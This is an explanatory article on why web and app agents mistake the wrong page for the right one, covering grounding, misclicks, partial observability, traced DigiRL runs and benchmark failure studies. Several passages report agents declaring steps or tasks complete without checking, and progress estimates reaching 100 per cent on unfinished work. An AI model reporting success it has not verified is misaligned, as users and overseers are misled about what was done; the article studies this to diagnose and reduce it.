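# False beliefs about progress in web and app agents: taking the wrong page for the right one

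## How an agent sees a page, acts on it and loses track of where it is

A web or app agent is a program that carries out a user's task on a website, phone or desktop roughly as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking, scrolling and typing. A multimodal language model, which takes in images as well as text, chooses each action. Ordinary software around the model captures the screen, passes it to the model and performs the chosen action. People use such agents to fill in forms, compare prices, test software and book travel.

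When a click misses and opens the wrong page, these agents are prone to continuing as if it were the right one. An agent may type a hotel search into another company's search box, fill in that company's form and then tell the user that the job is done. An agent has a *false state belief* when its reasoning or behaviour treats the website or device as being in a condition that it is not in. *Hallucinated progress* is a false state belief that a step of the task is complete.

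In an invented example, a user asks an agent to book a double room at the Hotel Miramar in Porto for two nights on a booking site named Larkstay. The agent has searched for the hotel and found it. There is a "Reserve" button beside the listing and an advertisement for a rival booking site just above it. The agent decides to press "Reserve".

### The loop

Google's developer documentation describes the cycle in four steps. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns an action, such as a click at a certain point. The program performs the action, then sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. It ends when the model stops returning actions or the program reaches a cap, which by default is ten rounds in the sample code of Anthropic's *Computer use tool* and twenty in OpenAI's. A *run* is the whole sequence of screens and actions in one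 attempt at a task.

The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) writes one turn of the loop as

*a*ₜ ~ π(*g*, *o*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

Here *g* is the user's goal, *o*ₜ is what the agent observes at step *t*, *m*ₜ is the record it keeps of earlier steps, if any, and π is the model's rule for choosing the next action *a*ₜ. The model can use only *g*, *o*ₜ, *m*ₜ and what it learnt in training. If it is wrong about which site it is on, either it misread these inputs or the inputs were poor.

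A *screenshot-only agent* sees only a picture of the screen. A *text-based agent* receives the page's structure as text, sometimes with a picture. This text is often the accessibility tree, the list of links, buttons and fields that browsers also supply to screen readers for blind users.

Developers differ more over what record of its earlier steps an agent gets. *SecAgent* (2026) compares agents that get only the current screenshot with agents that also get their past actions, their past actions and screenshots, or, in its own design, a running written summary. The agents in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) see up to three recent screenshots, each with the action that followed it. Those in *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) also get their own reasoning from the last few steps. Anthropic puts a screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which a model processes its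 input. For some models it suggests keeping the last three screenshots and dropping older ones in batches, though it advises against this for its newest models. Once a screenshot is dropped, the agent's only record of that page may be what it wrote about it at the time.

An agent also doesn't see the page again after every action. Anthropic's tool lets its model, Claude, send several actions together, such as clicking the search box, typing a query and taking a screenshot. The program runs them in order and may answer the click with a bare "OK", which means only that it sent the click to the screen, not that the click hit the right thing. The sample code stops the batch when an action raises an error, but a click on the wrong link doesn't raise one, so the program types the query into whatever now has the keyboard focus. Claude usually ends a batch with a screenshot, so it sees where the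 click went only after it has typed.

### From intention to click

Once the agent has decided to press "Reserve", it must identify the right element or point on the screen, a step researchers call *grounding*. The model can do this by giving coordinates. Claude uses pixels of the screenshot it has received, while Google's models use a grid from 0 to 1000 in each direction, which the developer's program scales to the real screen. Alternatively, the program gives each clickable element a numbered label beforehand, and the model answers with a label. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* puts these labels in the text, where a link reads "Getting started" followed by the tag ref_2. The agent software OpenClaw can take screenshots with its labels on them.

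Each mark belongs to one element, so the program can return an error if that element has disappeared, as OpenClaw does, whereas a coordinate within the screen always lands on something. A model can still choose the wrong label, however, and marks are often missing for content that the page's structure does not describe, such as a map drawn as an image. Anthropic recommends falling back on coordinates for such content.

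A *misclick* is a click that lands on something other than the element the agent intended. It can happen even when the agent's plan is correct. In an example from *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a model told to click "Notifications" correctly wrote that the option was below "Privacy and data" and above "Security and logins", but gave coordinates that did not match that position. The cause can also lie outside the model. Anthropic's sample code shrinks a screenshot of 1,512 by 982 pixels to about 88 per cent of its width and height, because the original exceeds the code's image limit. If a developer forgets to scale the model's coordinates back up, a click meant for a point 1,136 pixels from the left edge lands at 1,000, quite possibly on a different button.

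How often models miss depends heavily on the screen. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that the best open models they tested were 93 to 96 per cent accurate on ScreenSpot-v2, a standard collection of screenshots paired with instructions. In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B was 55 per cent accurate on the harder ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution images of professional software. These are small models, and large commercial ones may well do better.

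Where wrong clicks land is more relevant to false beliefs. Across ten models and five sets of screenshots, Zhang and colleagues found that about 74 to 88 per cent of wrong clicks hit another interface element rather than the empty background. Random clicks would have hit an element only 23 to 39 per cent of the time. Different models often picked the same wrong element, which suggests that certain wrong elements look right to models in general. The study tested single clicks on still images, so it doesn't show what an agent does after a wrong click.

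Yuan and colleagues did execute the clicks, on a code-hosting site and an online shop, and sorted the results: a new page, a new window, a request to the server, a dialog box, some other visible change, or nothing. About one in five off-target clicks on the code site and about one in three on the shop did what the instruction asked, mostly because the page offered the same link twice. On Larkstay, clicking the hotel's photograph may open the same page as clicking its name.

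A click in Larkstay's margin, by contrast, leaves the screen unchanged. An unchanged page after "I pressed Reserve" is fairly plain evidence that the click failed, though a slow page looks the same for a second or two. A click on the advertisement is harder to catch because it opens a new page, as the agent expected, with a search box, date fields and photographs of bedrooms. Checking whether the page changed won't reveal the mistake, so the agent has to notice that some detail, perhaps only the logo, is wrong.

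### What a screenshot leaves out

The *state* of a website or device is its actual condition, including what the screen does not show. In *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a desktop's state includes the visible interface, the clipboard, the keyboard focus, the files on disk and the running programs. The paper notes that a saved document and an unsaved one may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar. The agent receives an image of only part of the state and has to work out the rest, a problem called *partial observability*.

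An agent may not be shown the web address. A screenshot of a whole desktop usually includes the address bar, in small type. Screenshots from Anthropic's browser tool show the page without the window around it, so the program sends the address and the tab's title as text when the page changes. Google's sample code attaches the current address to every new screenshot. If a developer leaves this text out, an agent that sees only screenshots of the page has to recognise the site by its appearance.

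The screen may not show saved data or which account is in use. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) presents 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps where the same action on the same screen has different results, because someone had earlier moved a file, copied different text, reordered a list or set a timer. An agent cannot tell the two situations apart by studying the current screen more closely. It has to remember what it did or check, for instance by opening the folder.

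Page text can also differ from what is on the screen. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 225 elements from 38 live websites where the value in the page's structure disagreed with the value displayed. Some were clocks and price tickers whose captured text was out of date within seconds. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 88 of 335 failures to evidence that did not match the live screen. It also describes tools that keep reporting the underlying page while a dialog box covers it.

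The agent infers where it is from the latest observation and its record of how it got there. Probability theory has an exact rule for such inferences, but a language model makes them informally as it writes out its reasoning.

### Four outcomes of one click

"Belief" is shorthand here and implies nothing about inner experience. An agent believes it is on Larkstay if its written reasoning describes the page as Larkstay's, or if it behaves in a way that makes sense only on Larkstay. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) uses behaviour alone, counting a belief failure when an agent declares the run finished although a required change is missing, whether or not the agent claims success.

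An agent's behaviour and its written reasoning can both mislead. An agent may end a run because it has given up, not because it believes it has finished. Outside readers may see only a summary of the written reasoning, as with Anthropic's current models. Google's newer models attach a short "intent" to each action, but it comes before the click, so it records what the agent meant to do and not where it ended up. It is safest to attribute a false belief to an agent when its words and behaviour agree.

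In the table, the agent has just tried to press "Reserve" on Larkstay.

| What the click does | What the agent writes | What it does next | Wrong click? | False state belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens Larkstay's form for the Hotel Miramar | The booking form is open | Enters the dates | No | No |
| Lands in the margin and changes nothing | The page has not changed | Clicks again | Yes | No |
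| Opens the rival site | This is a different site | Goes back | Yes | No |
| Opens the rival site | The booking form is open | Enters the dates | Yes | Yes |

If an agent mistakes the rival's page for Larkstay's, it writes and does exactly what it would have if the click had worked, so someone reading only its text could not tell the two runs apart. The table omits a combination in which the click does nothing and the agent carries on as if the form had opened. This is also hallucinated progress, but the next screenshot makes the mistake more obvious.

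Clicking the advertisement is a wrong action, while entering the dates on the rival's page is an action based on a false belief. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between actions that are merely wrong and actions that rest on a misperceived context. The typing itself is faultless, since the right dates go into the right kind of box. Better grounding would make the stray click rarer, but it would not help an agent that is already on the rival's site and typing accurately.

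### Retry, reflection, rollback and recovery

A *retry* repeats the failed step from wherever the agent now is. This is sensible after the click in the margin, since the "Reserve" button is still on the page. On the rival's site, a second click at the same point hits whatever that page has there.

*Reflection* is the agent's own judgement, in its reasoning, of what has happened and what to do about it. For example, the agent may conclude that it is on another company's site and should return to Larkstay. Reflection adds to the record but doesn't change the website. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude "sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded without explicitly checking their results". It suggests combining reflection with retry by instructing Claude to take a screenshot after each step, write one sentence on what the screenshot shows and whether the step succeeded, and retry the step if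 it failed.

*Rollback* returns the environment to an earlier state of the run. The simplest form is the back button. A more complex form resets the environment and replays the earlier actions up to a chosen point. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Recovery* that live websites and operating systems often do not allow a reset, and that replaying takes a lot of work in long runs. The back button brings Larkstay's listing back to the screen, but if the agent has already submitted the guest's name and email address, the rival still has them.

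*Recovery* means getting from the erroneous state back to one from which the agent completes the task. The agent can do this by rollback, or by typing Larkstay's address and searching for the hotel again. Bang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an agent that restores an earlier state by its own actions. They count the state as restored only if the same later actions would produce the same outcome as they would have from the original state. A matching screenshot is not enough, because a hidden setting may have changed. For example, if the agent gets back to the Miramar listing but Larkstay has reset the dates to tonight without showing the change, repeating the remaining clicks exactly will book the wrong nights.

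An agent seldom starts any of this unless it has noticed that something is wrong. If it has mistaken the rival's form for Larkstay's, an instruction to try again after a failed step gives it no reason to stop, because it believes the step succeeded.

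## Traced runs: the Google search bar taken for a shop's search bar

*DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training agents to operate Android phones, gives the first clear description of this failure. It compares agents built on two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with smaller models trained specifically to use phones. Newer models have long since replaced all of them, so these runs don't show how often current agents fail.

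The GPT-4V agents picked elements by numbered label, with commands such as tap(5). Each reply also contained a description of the screen, a "thought" about the next step, and a one- or two-sentence summary of what the agent had done so far. The next prompt included a summary of past actions. These runs are useful here because the thoughts show which page the agent believed it was on.

### The newegg.com run

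Newegg is an American online shop for computers and parts. An agent built on GPT-4V had to go to newegg.com, search for the gaming computer "alienware area 51", and select the first result.

The agent opened Chrome and typed "newegg.com". It then wrote that it would tap the search or go button to load the site. Instead, it tapped the "x" in the search bar, which deleted the address and left the phone on Google.

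The agent next planned to clear the text in the address bar and enter the product's name. If the "x" had just emptied the bar, there was nothing left to clear, so the agent seems to have relied more on its plan than on what the screen showed. At the fifth step, it decided to type the product's name "since the browser has already navigated to the Newegg website". It typed "alienware area 51" into Google's bar, wrote that it would now submit the query on the Newegg website, and tapped what it took for the search button. Bai and colleagues report that it did not try to open the shop again and that the rest of the run failed too.

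This is a fairly secure case of a false state belief because the agent's words and behaviour agree. The behaviour alone would not be enough, since someone who knew that Newegg had failed to open might also type the product's name into Google to find it another way.

Bai and colleagues conclude that the agent mistook Google's search bar for Newegg's, but the agent kept calling the bar "the address bar". Chrome sends a product name typed into its address bar to a web search engine, whichever shop's page is open, so the agent would probably have searched the web even if Newegg had loaded. Its thoughts are good evidence that it was wrong about which site had opened, but weaker evidence that it confused one search bar with another. According to the paper's main text, the agent searched Google for "alien area 51 ebay". Those words appear nowhere in the printed steps, though they may come from a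 later one.

The belief could have come from the agent's summaries, which it wrote in the same reply as each action, before it could see the result. After the missed tap, its summary may well have recorded the address as entered and "go" as pressed, while the new screenshot showed Google. This is a guess, because the printed trace includes only thoughts and actions.

### An advertisement and a voice-input screen

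In another run, the GPT-4V agent had to search the retail site costco.com for "acer predator", a line of gaming computers, and select the first result. It reached the site and typed the query, but when it tried to tap the search button, it opened an advertisement on Costco's site instead. The agent wrote that it should keep swiping through "the product listings" to find the item, and swiped twice.

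This is also a false state belief, but about the page rather than the site. The agent behaved as though its search had gone through. The product it wanted wasn't in view, which was a clue that the search hadn't worked. But a product can also be out of view because it is further down a long list, and the agent assumed this was the reason. Scrolling through the advertisement's results could not correct the mistake.

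In the third case, one of the agents trained on human demonstrations was asked what was on the menu at In-N-Out, a burger chain. It accidentally opened the phone's voice-input screen and stayed there until it ran out of steps. Bai and colleagues don't report the agent's thoughts for this run, and nothing they do report suggests that it took the voice screen for a menu or a page of search results. It may simply not have known how to leave. The run shows that the agent was unable to recover, but it isn't evidence for or against a false belief.

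### Three groups of failure

In a user study by Bai and colleagues, people labelled the outcomes of the agents' runs. The labels covered six kinds of failure. The researchers set aside one, technical faults such as an app that was not installed, and merged the other five into three groups.

An agent failed to recover if a mistake, such as opening a wrong Google search page, took it somewhere from which it could not quickly resume the task. It got stuck midway if it kept missing a link or never managed to start typing. This group also included runs with no reasonable attempt. An agent arrived at the wrong goal if it stopped on a relevant but wrong page and thought it had finished, for example after finding a MacBook on Costco's site when the task named eBay. This group also included runs where the agent quit or pressed the home button too early.

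The GPT-4V and Gemini agents failed mainly by arriving at the wrong goal, which Bai and colleagues attribute to "hallucinatory reasoning". Failure to recover from mistakes was a major problem for AutoUI and CogAgent, which were trained on demonstrations.

The wrong-goal group can't be used as a count of false beliefs. An agent that presses the home button early may know that the task is unfinished. The newegg.com run fits the description of a failure to recover, since the agent was on a wrong Google page and never got back on track. If people label runs by how they ended, they could put two agents with the same false belief into different groups because one declared success and the other ran out of steps.

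### What training changed

Bai and colleagues tested the agents on 96 shopping tasks and 96 general tasks, such as finding a restaurant or searching for flights. The shopping tasks covered five American shops and had a limit of 20 steps. They ranged from opening a shop's site to searching it and selecting the first result. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

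| Agent | How it learnt | Web Shopping | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V with numbered elements | Prompt only | 8.3 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with numbered elements | Prompt only | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| AppAgent with GPT-4V | Prompt plus notes from exploring beforehand | 8.3 | 17.7 |
| AppAgent with Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompt plus notes from exploring beforehand | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| AutoUI | Imitating human demonstrations | 17.7 | 14.6 |
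| CogAgent | Imitating human demonstrations | 38.5 | 25.0 |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | Copying successful runs, stored only | 45.8 | 50.7 |
| DigiRL | Reinforcement learning, stored runs only | 45.8 | 62.8 |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | Copying successful runs, stored then new | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| DigiRL | Reinforcement learning, stored then new runs | 67.2 | 71.9 |

The gap between 8.3 and 67.2 per cent doesn't measure how much training reduced false beliefs, because DigiRL had practised on the same five shops and GPT-4V had not. AutoUI, the starting model for both DigiRL and filtered behaviour cloning, is a fairer comparison. Further training on stored runs raised its score on the shopping tasks from 17.7 to 45.8 per cent with either method. DigiRL did better than filtered behaviour cloning on these tasks only once the agents could make new attempts and learn from them.

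The scores are a little uncertain, though DigiRL ranks first regardless. When people rather than Gemini graded the shopping runs, AppAgent with GPT-4V rose to 13.5 per cent and AutoUI to 18.8, while the best DigiRL agent fell from 71.9 per cent to 68.8. The abstract on the project's web page also gives CogAgent 14.4 per cent, far below the figure in the results table.

Training reduced all three groups of failure. Bai and colleagues judged that failure to recover probably fell most consistently.

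### How a value for each screen teaches an agent to go back

DigiRL trained its agent by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its own actions. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked at each screenshot and gave a reward of 1 if it showed the completed task, and 0 otherwise. The researchers' instructions to Gemini included worked examples, one of which closely resembles the newegg.com run. In this example, the task is to go to bestbuy.com, but the screenshot shows someone searching for "bestbuy.com" in Google, and the correct verdict is failure. An agent that took Google for the shop and stopped there should therefore have received a reward of 0.

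A reward at the end of a run doesn't reveal which of its actions helped. DigiRL therefore also learnt a *state value*, written *V*(*s*, *c*), an estimate of how likely the agent is to complete task *c* from screen *s*. If an action takes the agent from screen *s*ₜ to screen *s*ₜ₊₁ without finishing the task, the change in value is

*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *c*) − *V*(*s*ₜ, *c*)

The score for an action combines this change with the final result of the run. The weight on the final result halves with every step between the action and the end, so early in a long run the change in value matters far more than the final result. DigiRL trains the agent to repeat an action only if its score exceeds 1/*H*, where *H* is the maximum number of steps. With a limit of 20 steps, the threshold is 0.05.

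Suppose that Costco's search page has a value of 0.5 and an advertisement has a value of 0.1 (both numbers are invented). Early in a run, the agent taps the advertisement by mistake, goes back, and later completes the task. DigiRL discards the mistaken tap because it lowers the value by 0.4, and keeps the action of going back as a training example because it raises the value by 0.4. Filtered behaviour cloning imitates every action in a successful run, including the mistaken tap.

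Bai and colleagues show the result in a run on bestbuy.com. After straying from the task, the DigiRL agent returned to the original screen and searched from there, whereas AutoUI stayed stuck. They explain that the original screen has a high value because the agent can succeed from it. An agent trained like this can recover without stating that it is on the wrong page, as long as it has learnt that going back from similar screens tends to help.

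That explanation fits the method, but the experiments don't test it on its own. Removing the step-by-step scores lowered DigiRL's overall success on the shopping tasks by about 12 per cent, and recovery is only one contributor to overall success. Bai and colleagues also point to a broader benefit of practice, which is that it exposes a model to similar mistakes beforehand, so it is less likely to land on a screen it has never seen and has no idea how to leave. Later researchers have developed other ways of training agents to recover.

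### How far to trust a written thought

The evidence for a false belief in the newegg.com run depends heavily on one sentence that the agent wrote. Another run in the same paper gives a reason not to rely on such sentences. GPT-4V had to set an alarm for 4pm, and it wrote that it should set the minutes to "00" but then tapped an element that did something else.

*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) requires a faithful agent to base its response on what the interface shows and to act as its reasoning says it will. The agent in the alarm run failed the second requirement because its action did not match its reasoning. The agent that typed "alienware area 51" failed the first because its reasoning did not match the screen, although its action matched its reasoning well enough.

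Mismatches like the one in the alarm run are common. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested six phone models on three sets of tasks, using another model to work out which action each piece of reasoning implied. In 14 of the 18 combinations of model and task set, the models more often performed a wrong action after reasoning towards the right one than the right action after reasoning towards a wrong one. On one set of tasks, even a model with 72 billion parameters showed the first kind of mismatch in more than a tenth of steps. The second kind, which Dong and colleagues attribute to shortcuts learnt in training, is more awkward for anyone inferring beliefs from text. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) likewise cautions that an agent's stated reasons may be plausible justifications after the fact.

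A model's stated reason for an action can come after it has settled on that action. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, not on phones, in which gpt-oss-20b had to find its way through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the text explicitly committed to a move, the preference had settled before that commitment. In three further examples, the model correctly reported, when asked separately, that a wall blocked the way, yet it chose to walk into the wall.

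The reasoning text is probably more than commentary, because changing it changes what the model does. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it put a probability of 60 to 67 per cent on the move that matched that reasoning and 13 to 17 per cent on the move it had originally made. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, found something similar with agents that had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. When given reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the agents followed that reasoning even though it contradicted their own history.

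Mouseli and Moayedi also tested outdated notes. An agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but an announcement in its latest observation implied that the file was now locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes in the prompt and 10 of 75 without them. When it reasoned afresh before acting, it still moved the file in 21 cases with the notes. These were small models working with text rather than screenshots, but the results make it more plausible that a line in GPT-4V's own record about having opened Newegg could have outweighed a screenshot of Google.

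The sentence about Newegg may therefore have helped cause the typing as well as expressing the belief behind it. Testing this would have required rerunning the step with the sentence altered. The trace does show that the agent produced a false description of its situation and then acted in keeping with it.

These runs can't establish how common the mistake was, because Bai and colleagues chose the newegg.com, costco.com and alarm runs to illustrate how GPT-4V fails. They also present runs on four randomly drawn tasks, but label the failures only with brief phrases such as "got stuck", "wrong page" and "could not search". These labels don't show whether an agent on a wrong page mistook it for the right one.

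Bai and colleagues name poor grounding as the primary cause of these failures, meaning that GPT-4V made sensible plans but could not carry them out on the screen. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), published a few months earlier, also makes grounding a condition in its title, and notes that a single web page can contain thousands of elements. On newegg.com the elements were numbered, but the agent still chose the number of the wrong one.

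Grounding explains the first error in both shopping runs but is a less convincing explanation of what followed. The newegg.com agent had a limit of 20 steps, so it could have typed the address again and looked for another button. It might have missed again, but it didn't try, and its stated reason was that Newegg was already open.

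## Counting failures in recorded runs

To find out how often agents mistake one page for another, researchers have to review every run in a set and record what went wrong in each. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, but none had a category for false beliefs about state. The reader therefore has to work out which categories include such beliefs and what else those categories cover.

### Four kinds of failure in a small model's runs

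*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* comes closest to counting false beliefs. Its agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and saw only screenshots. They attempted 316 desktop tasks from OSWorld and 50 browser tasks from WebForge, two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Each run was limited to 50 steps. On a third benchmark, AgentNetBench, the agent only had to predict single actions from stored screenshots.

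An AI judge read the record of each failure and gave it every label that applied:

- *Cognitive failure*: the agent misunderstands the task, the next step or what counts as success.
- *Visual state misunderstanding*: the agent misreads the screen, for instance by taking a dialog box to be open when it is closed.
- *Hidden operation blindness*: the agent doesn't find a command that is out of sight, such as one in a menu or behind a keyboard shortcut.
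- *Grounding error*: the agent intends the right target, but its click misses.

The judge may call a failure a grounding error only if the agent names the correct target in its reasoning. An agent that means to press "Reserve" but hits the advertisement has made a grounding error. If the agent clicks the advertisement on purpose because it mistook it for Larkstay's own listing, the failure is visual or cognitive.

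False state beliefs fall into two of the four categories. Believing that a form or sort order has already changed counts as a visual misunderstanding. "Assuming a failed action succeeded", which is almost by definition hallucinated progress, counts as a cognitive failure, along with wrong formulas and misunderstood instructions. This makes some sense because an agent can assume success without looking at the screen, but the cognitive category is the broadest of the four, and readers can't count hallucinated progress separately within it.

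The table gives the results on OSWorld as percentages of all tasks, including those the agent completed.

| What the agent received from earlier runs | Tasks completed | Cognitive | Visual | Hidden operation | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 67.1 | 27.5 |
| Whole screenshots | 20.4 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 78.8 | 36.1 |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 32.1 |
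| Cropped screenshots, with a narrower search and an error detector | 27.2 | 67.1 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 22.5 |

In the top row, the agent failed about 82 per cent of the tasks and the four labels add up to 250 per cent, so failed runs averaged about three labels each. The judge labelled nearly every failed run a cognitive failure, so that label is useless for telling failures apart. About nine in ten included a misread screen. The judge was told to identify root causes, but with about three per run, it is hard to know how much the misreading mattered.

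The agent in this study was also weak. By July 2026, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench*, the best agents completed more than 85 per cent of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. The study also reports no comparison between its AI judge and human labellers. This matters because *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges of agents' runs rely more on the agent's own account than on the screen, so they are likely to miss a false belief that the agent states with confidence.

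Results differed on the other two benchmarks. On WebForge, 70 per cent of tasks had a grounding error and only 8 per cent had a hidden operation. The paper attributes the first figure to small, crowded click targets and the second to controls that are mostly visible. The agent completed one of the 50 tasks. On AgentNetBench, visual misunderstanding was the most common label, at 45.1 per cent of single actions. The screenshots there came from stored sequences, so the agent's own earlier mistakes could not have caused these misreadings.

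### What past screenshots changed

In addition to recent screenshots from its own run, the agent saw screenshots from earlier runs on other tasks. These were meant to help it recognise a similar situation and see what had worked there.

With whole screenshots, cognitive failures and misread screens became less common, while hidden-operation failures and grounding errors became more common. According to the paper, the extra images help the agent work out where it is but fill its input with irrelevant detail. The drop in misread screens is smaller than it looks, because the agent also completed a few more tasks and completed tasks get no labels. As a share of failed runs, misread screens fell only from about 89 to 87 per cent, while grounding errors rose from about a third to 45 per cent.

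Cropping the stored screenshots to the region around each action helped with hidden operations but hardly affected misread screens. The large fall, to 32.3 per cent, came only with the full system. The paper attributes this to the system's narrower search for relevant examples. But the system also includes an AI detector that examines each proposed action and blocks it if the agent seems to be in an erroneous state. Every version in the table has both features or neither, so either could have caused the fall.

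One case suggests the detector mattered. An agent had to stream a video in the media player VLC. It opened the right dialog box but missed the "Play" button and assumed the task was complete. Cropped screenshots alone did not correct this. When the detector flagged the run, the system supplied examples of recovery from similar situations, and the agent reopened the dialog with a keyboard shortcut and finished the task. As on newegg.com, the error came from a missed click that the agent took for a successful one.

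### Runs that only looked like failures

When an agent reports that it has finished and the benchmark records a failure, the agent is sometimes right, so not every such run is a case of hallucinated progress. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 public runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had scored as failures, and judged 23 of those verdicts (15.3 per cent) to be wrong. In 16 of the 23 runs, the agent had done the task but the automatic checker rejected a valid result, such as a correct list of five book recommendations from a forum. In the other seven, the task itself was broken. One asked for the battery percentage on a machine that reported no battery.

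Gan, He and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same rate in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. An agent built on GPT-5.5 attempted 165 tasks on copies of shops, forums and similar sites. Reviewers checked the 114 runs recorded as failures and found that 12 had actually succeeded. Neither audit checked runs that the benchmarks had passed, so false beliefs in those runs remain uncounted.

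### Repeating, stopping early and not checking

Dong and colleagues removed the wrong verdicts and five unclear cases, then assigned a single cause to each of the 122 genuine failures that remained. Checking failures were the most common, with 48 runs (39.3 per cent), followed by planning failures with 43 (35.2 per cent). Grounding and execution failures accounted for 17 (13.9 per cent), and only nine of those involved choosing the wrong control or coordinates. The other 14 runs fitted none of these groups or were ambiguous.

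Of the 48 checking failures, 36 were runs in which the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. This makes the count weaker support than it looks for the view that agents fail mainly because they don't notice their mistakes. In one run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page went on showing "No Results". An agent that believes a step is complete normally moves on, so the repeated clicking suggests that this one did not believe the step was complete, even if it failed to grasp that clicking wouldn't help. The eight runs that ended too early and the four with a missed or faulty check are better candidates for hallucinated progress. Together they make up about a tenth of the genuine failures, and some of the agents that stopped early may have given up.

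The labels are somewhat unreliable. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people independently relabelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the two models was 0.71 on whether a run had really failed but only 0.41 on why. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude changed 13.

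Gan and colleagues also assigned each genuine failure one main cause from a list of 16, but they used human reviewers. In 32 of 102 failed runs, the agent mainly scrolled up and down without learning anything new. In another 13 it answered too early, in 13 it ran out of steps while still exploring, and in eight it left a form or edit incomplete. The reviewers gave at most one run the label "wrong page or site".

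This agent was unlikely to lose track of where it was very often, because it had information and checks that a screenshot-only agent lacks. Its input at every step included the current web address and a simplified text of the page, and after each action a separate prompt was used to check whether the intended effect had occurred.

The agent often overestimated its progress. It kept a written estimate of how much of the task was done, and in 18 of the 102 failed runs this estimate reached at least 80 per cent, including seven where it reached 100. In one run, the agent was supposed to produce a February sales report. It entered the dates but never ran the report, yet its notes recorded substantial progress. A reviewer could reasonably classify that run as a premature answer or an incomplete form, and either label would leave the agent's false belief unrecorded.

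### Where progress stops

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded which steps moved a task forward, rather than assigning causes to failures. It divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which an agent could attempt only after completing earlier ones. Human annotators labelled each step in a set of runs by the subgoal it served, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, then applied the same scheme to 14 models. The judge matched human labels on 94.1 per cent of subgoals, compared with 95.6 per cent for an independent human reviewer.

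Clicks advanced the task 92.5 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.8 and 39.0 per cent of the time for Minimax M3, an open-weights Chinese model. M3's keyboard actions did so 78.2 per cent of the time, so its trouble was largely with the pointer. It often missed basic targets, such as the "x" that closes a window, which the Claude and GPT-5.6 models rarely did. A click can hit its target and still not advance the task, so these figures are not misclick rates. The AI judge was also noticeably worse than people at deciding whether a step had made progress.

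On average, M3 spent 64 steps on each possible subgoal that it never completed, while Claude Opus 5 spent about 10. Strong models can also waste many steps. In one run, Opus 5 spent 59 on irrelevant actions. The step labels show the delay but not what the agent believed during it. It may even have underestimated its progress. *EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that could have finished a task in customer-management software after its fifth step, but misread the page, carried on and eventually gave a wrong answer.

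### False beliefs caused by faulty tools

The model may also be wrong because the software around it gave it wrong information. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* examines this software in 40 open-source agent programs. The researchers collected about 2,000 problem reports from GitHub and confirmed 99 defects. They then looked for the same defects in the other programs, which brought the total to 335 confirmed failures, and manually sorted these by the point at which the software first went wrong.

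In the 88 failures mentioned earlier, the tool went wrong while gathering evidence about the screen. The paper's averages imply that in about 35 of these, it reported an element that wasn't on the page, claimed completion without evidence, or otherwise described something that did not exist. In about 39, it matched the intended target to the wrong element or position, or rejected a usable one. In about 14, it left out part of the state, such as which window was on top.

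A hidden window caused a failure in the program UI-TARS-desktop, whose agent had to send a greeting on WhatsApp. While the agent works, the program keeps a small transparent status window above everything else on the desktop. The agent typed the message and chose the right position for the "send" button, but the status window covered that position and received the click, so the message was never sent. Better visual perception would not have helped much, because the agent's input did not indicate which window would receive the click.

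In about 11 failures outside the 88, a tool reported success too early after an action. The program cua, for instance, confirms a key press while the operating system is still drawing the result, so the next screenshot shows the old screen and the action appears to have failed. A model that relies on the screenshot may repeat an action that has already taken effect, while one that learns to rely on the message will eventually accept a wrong one. Another program, Skyvern, marks an action as completed without looking at the page again.

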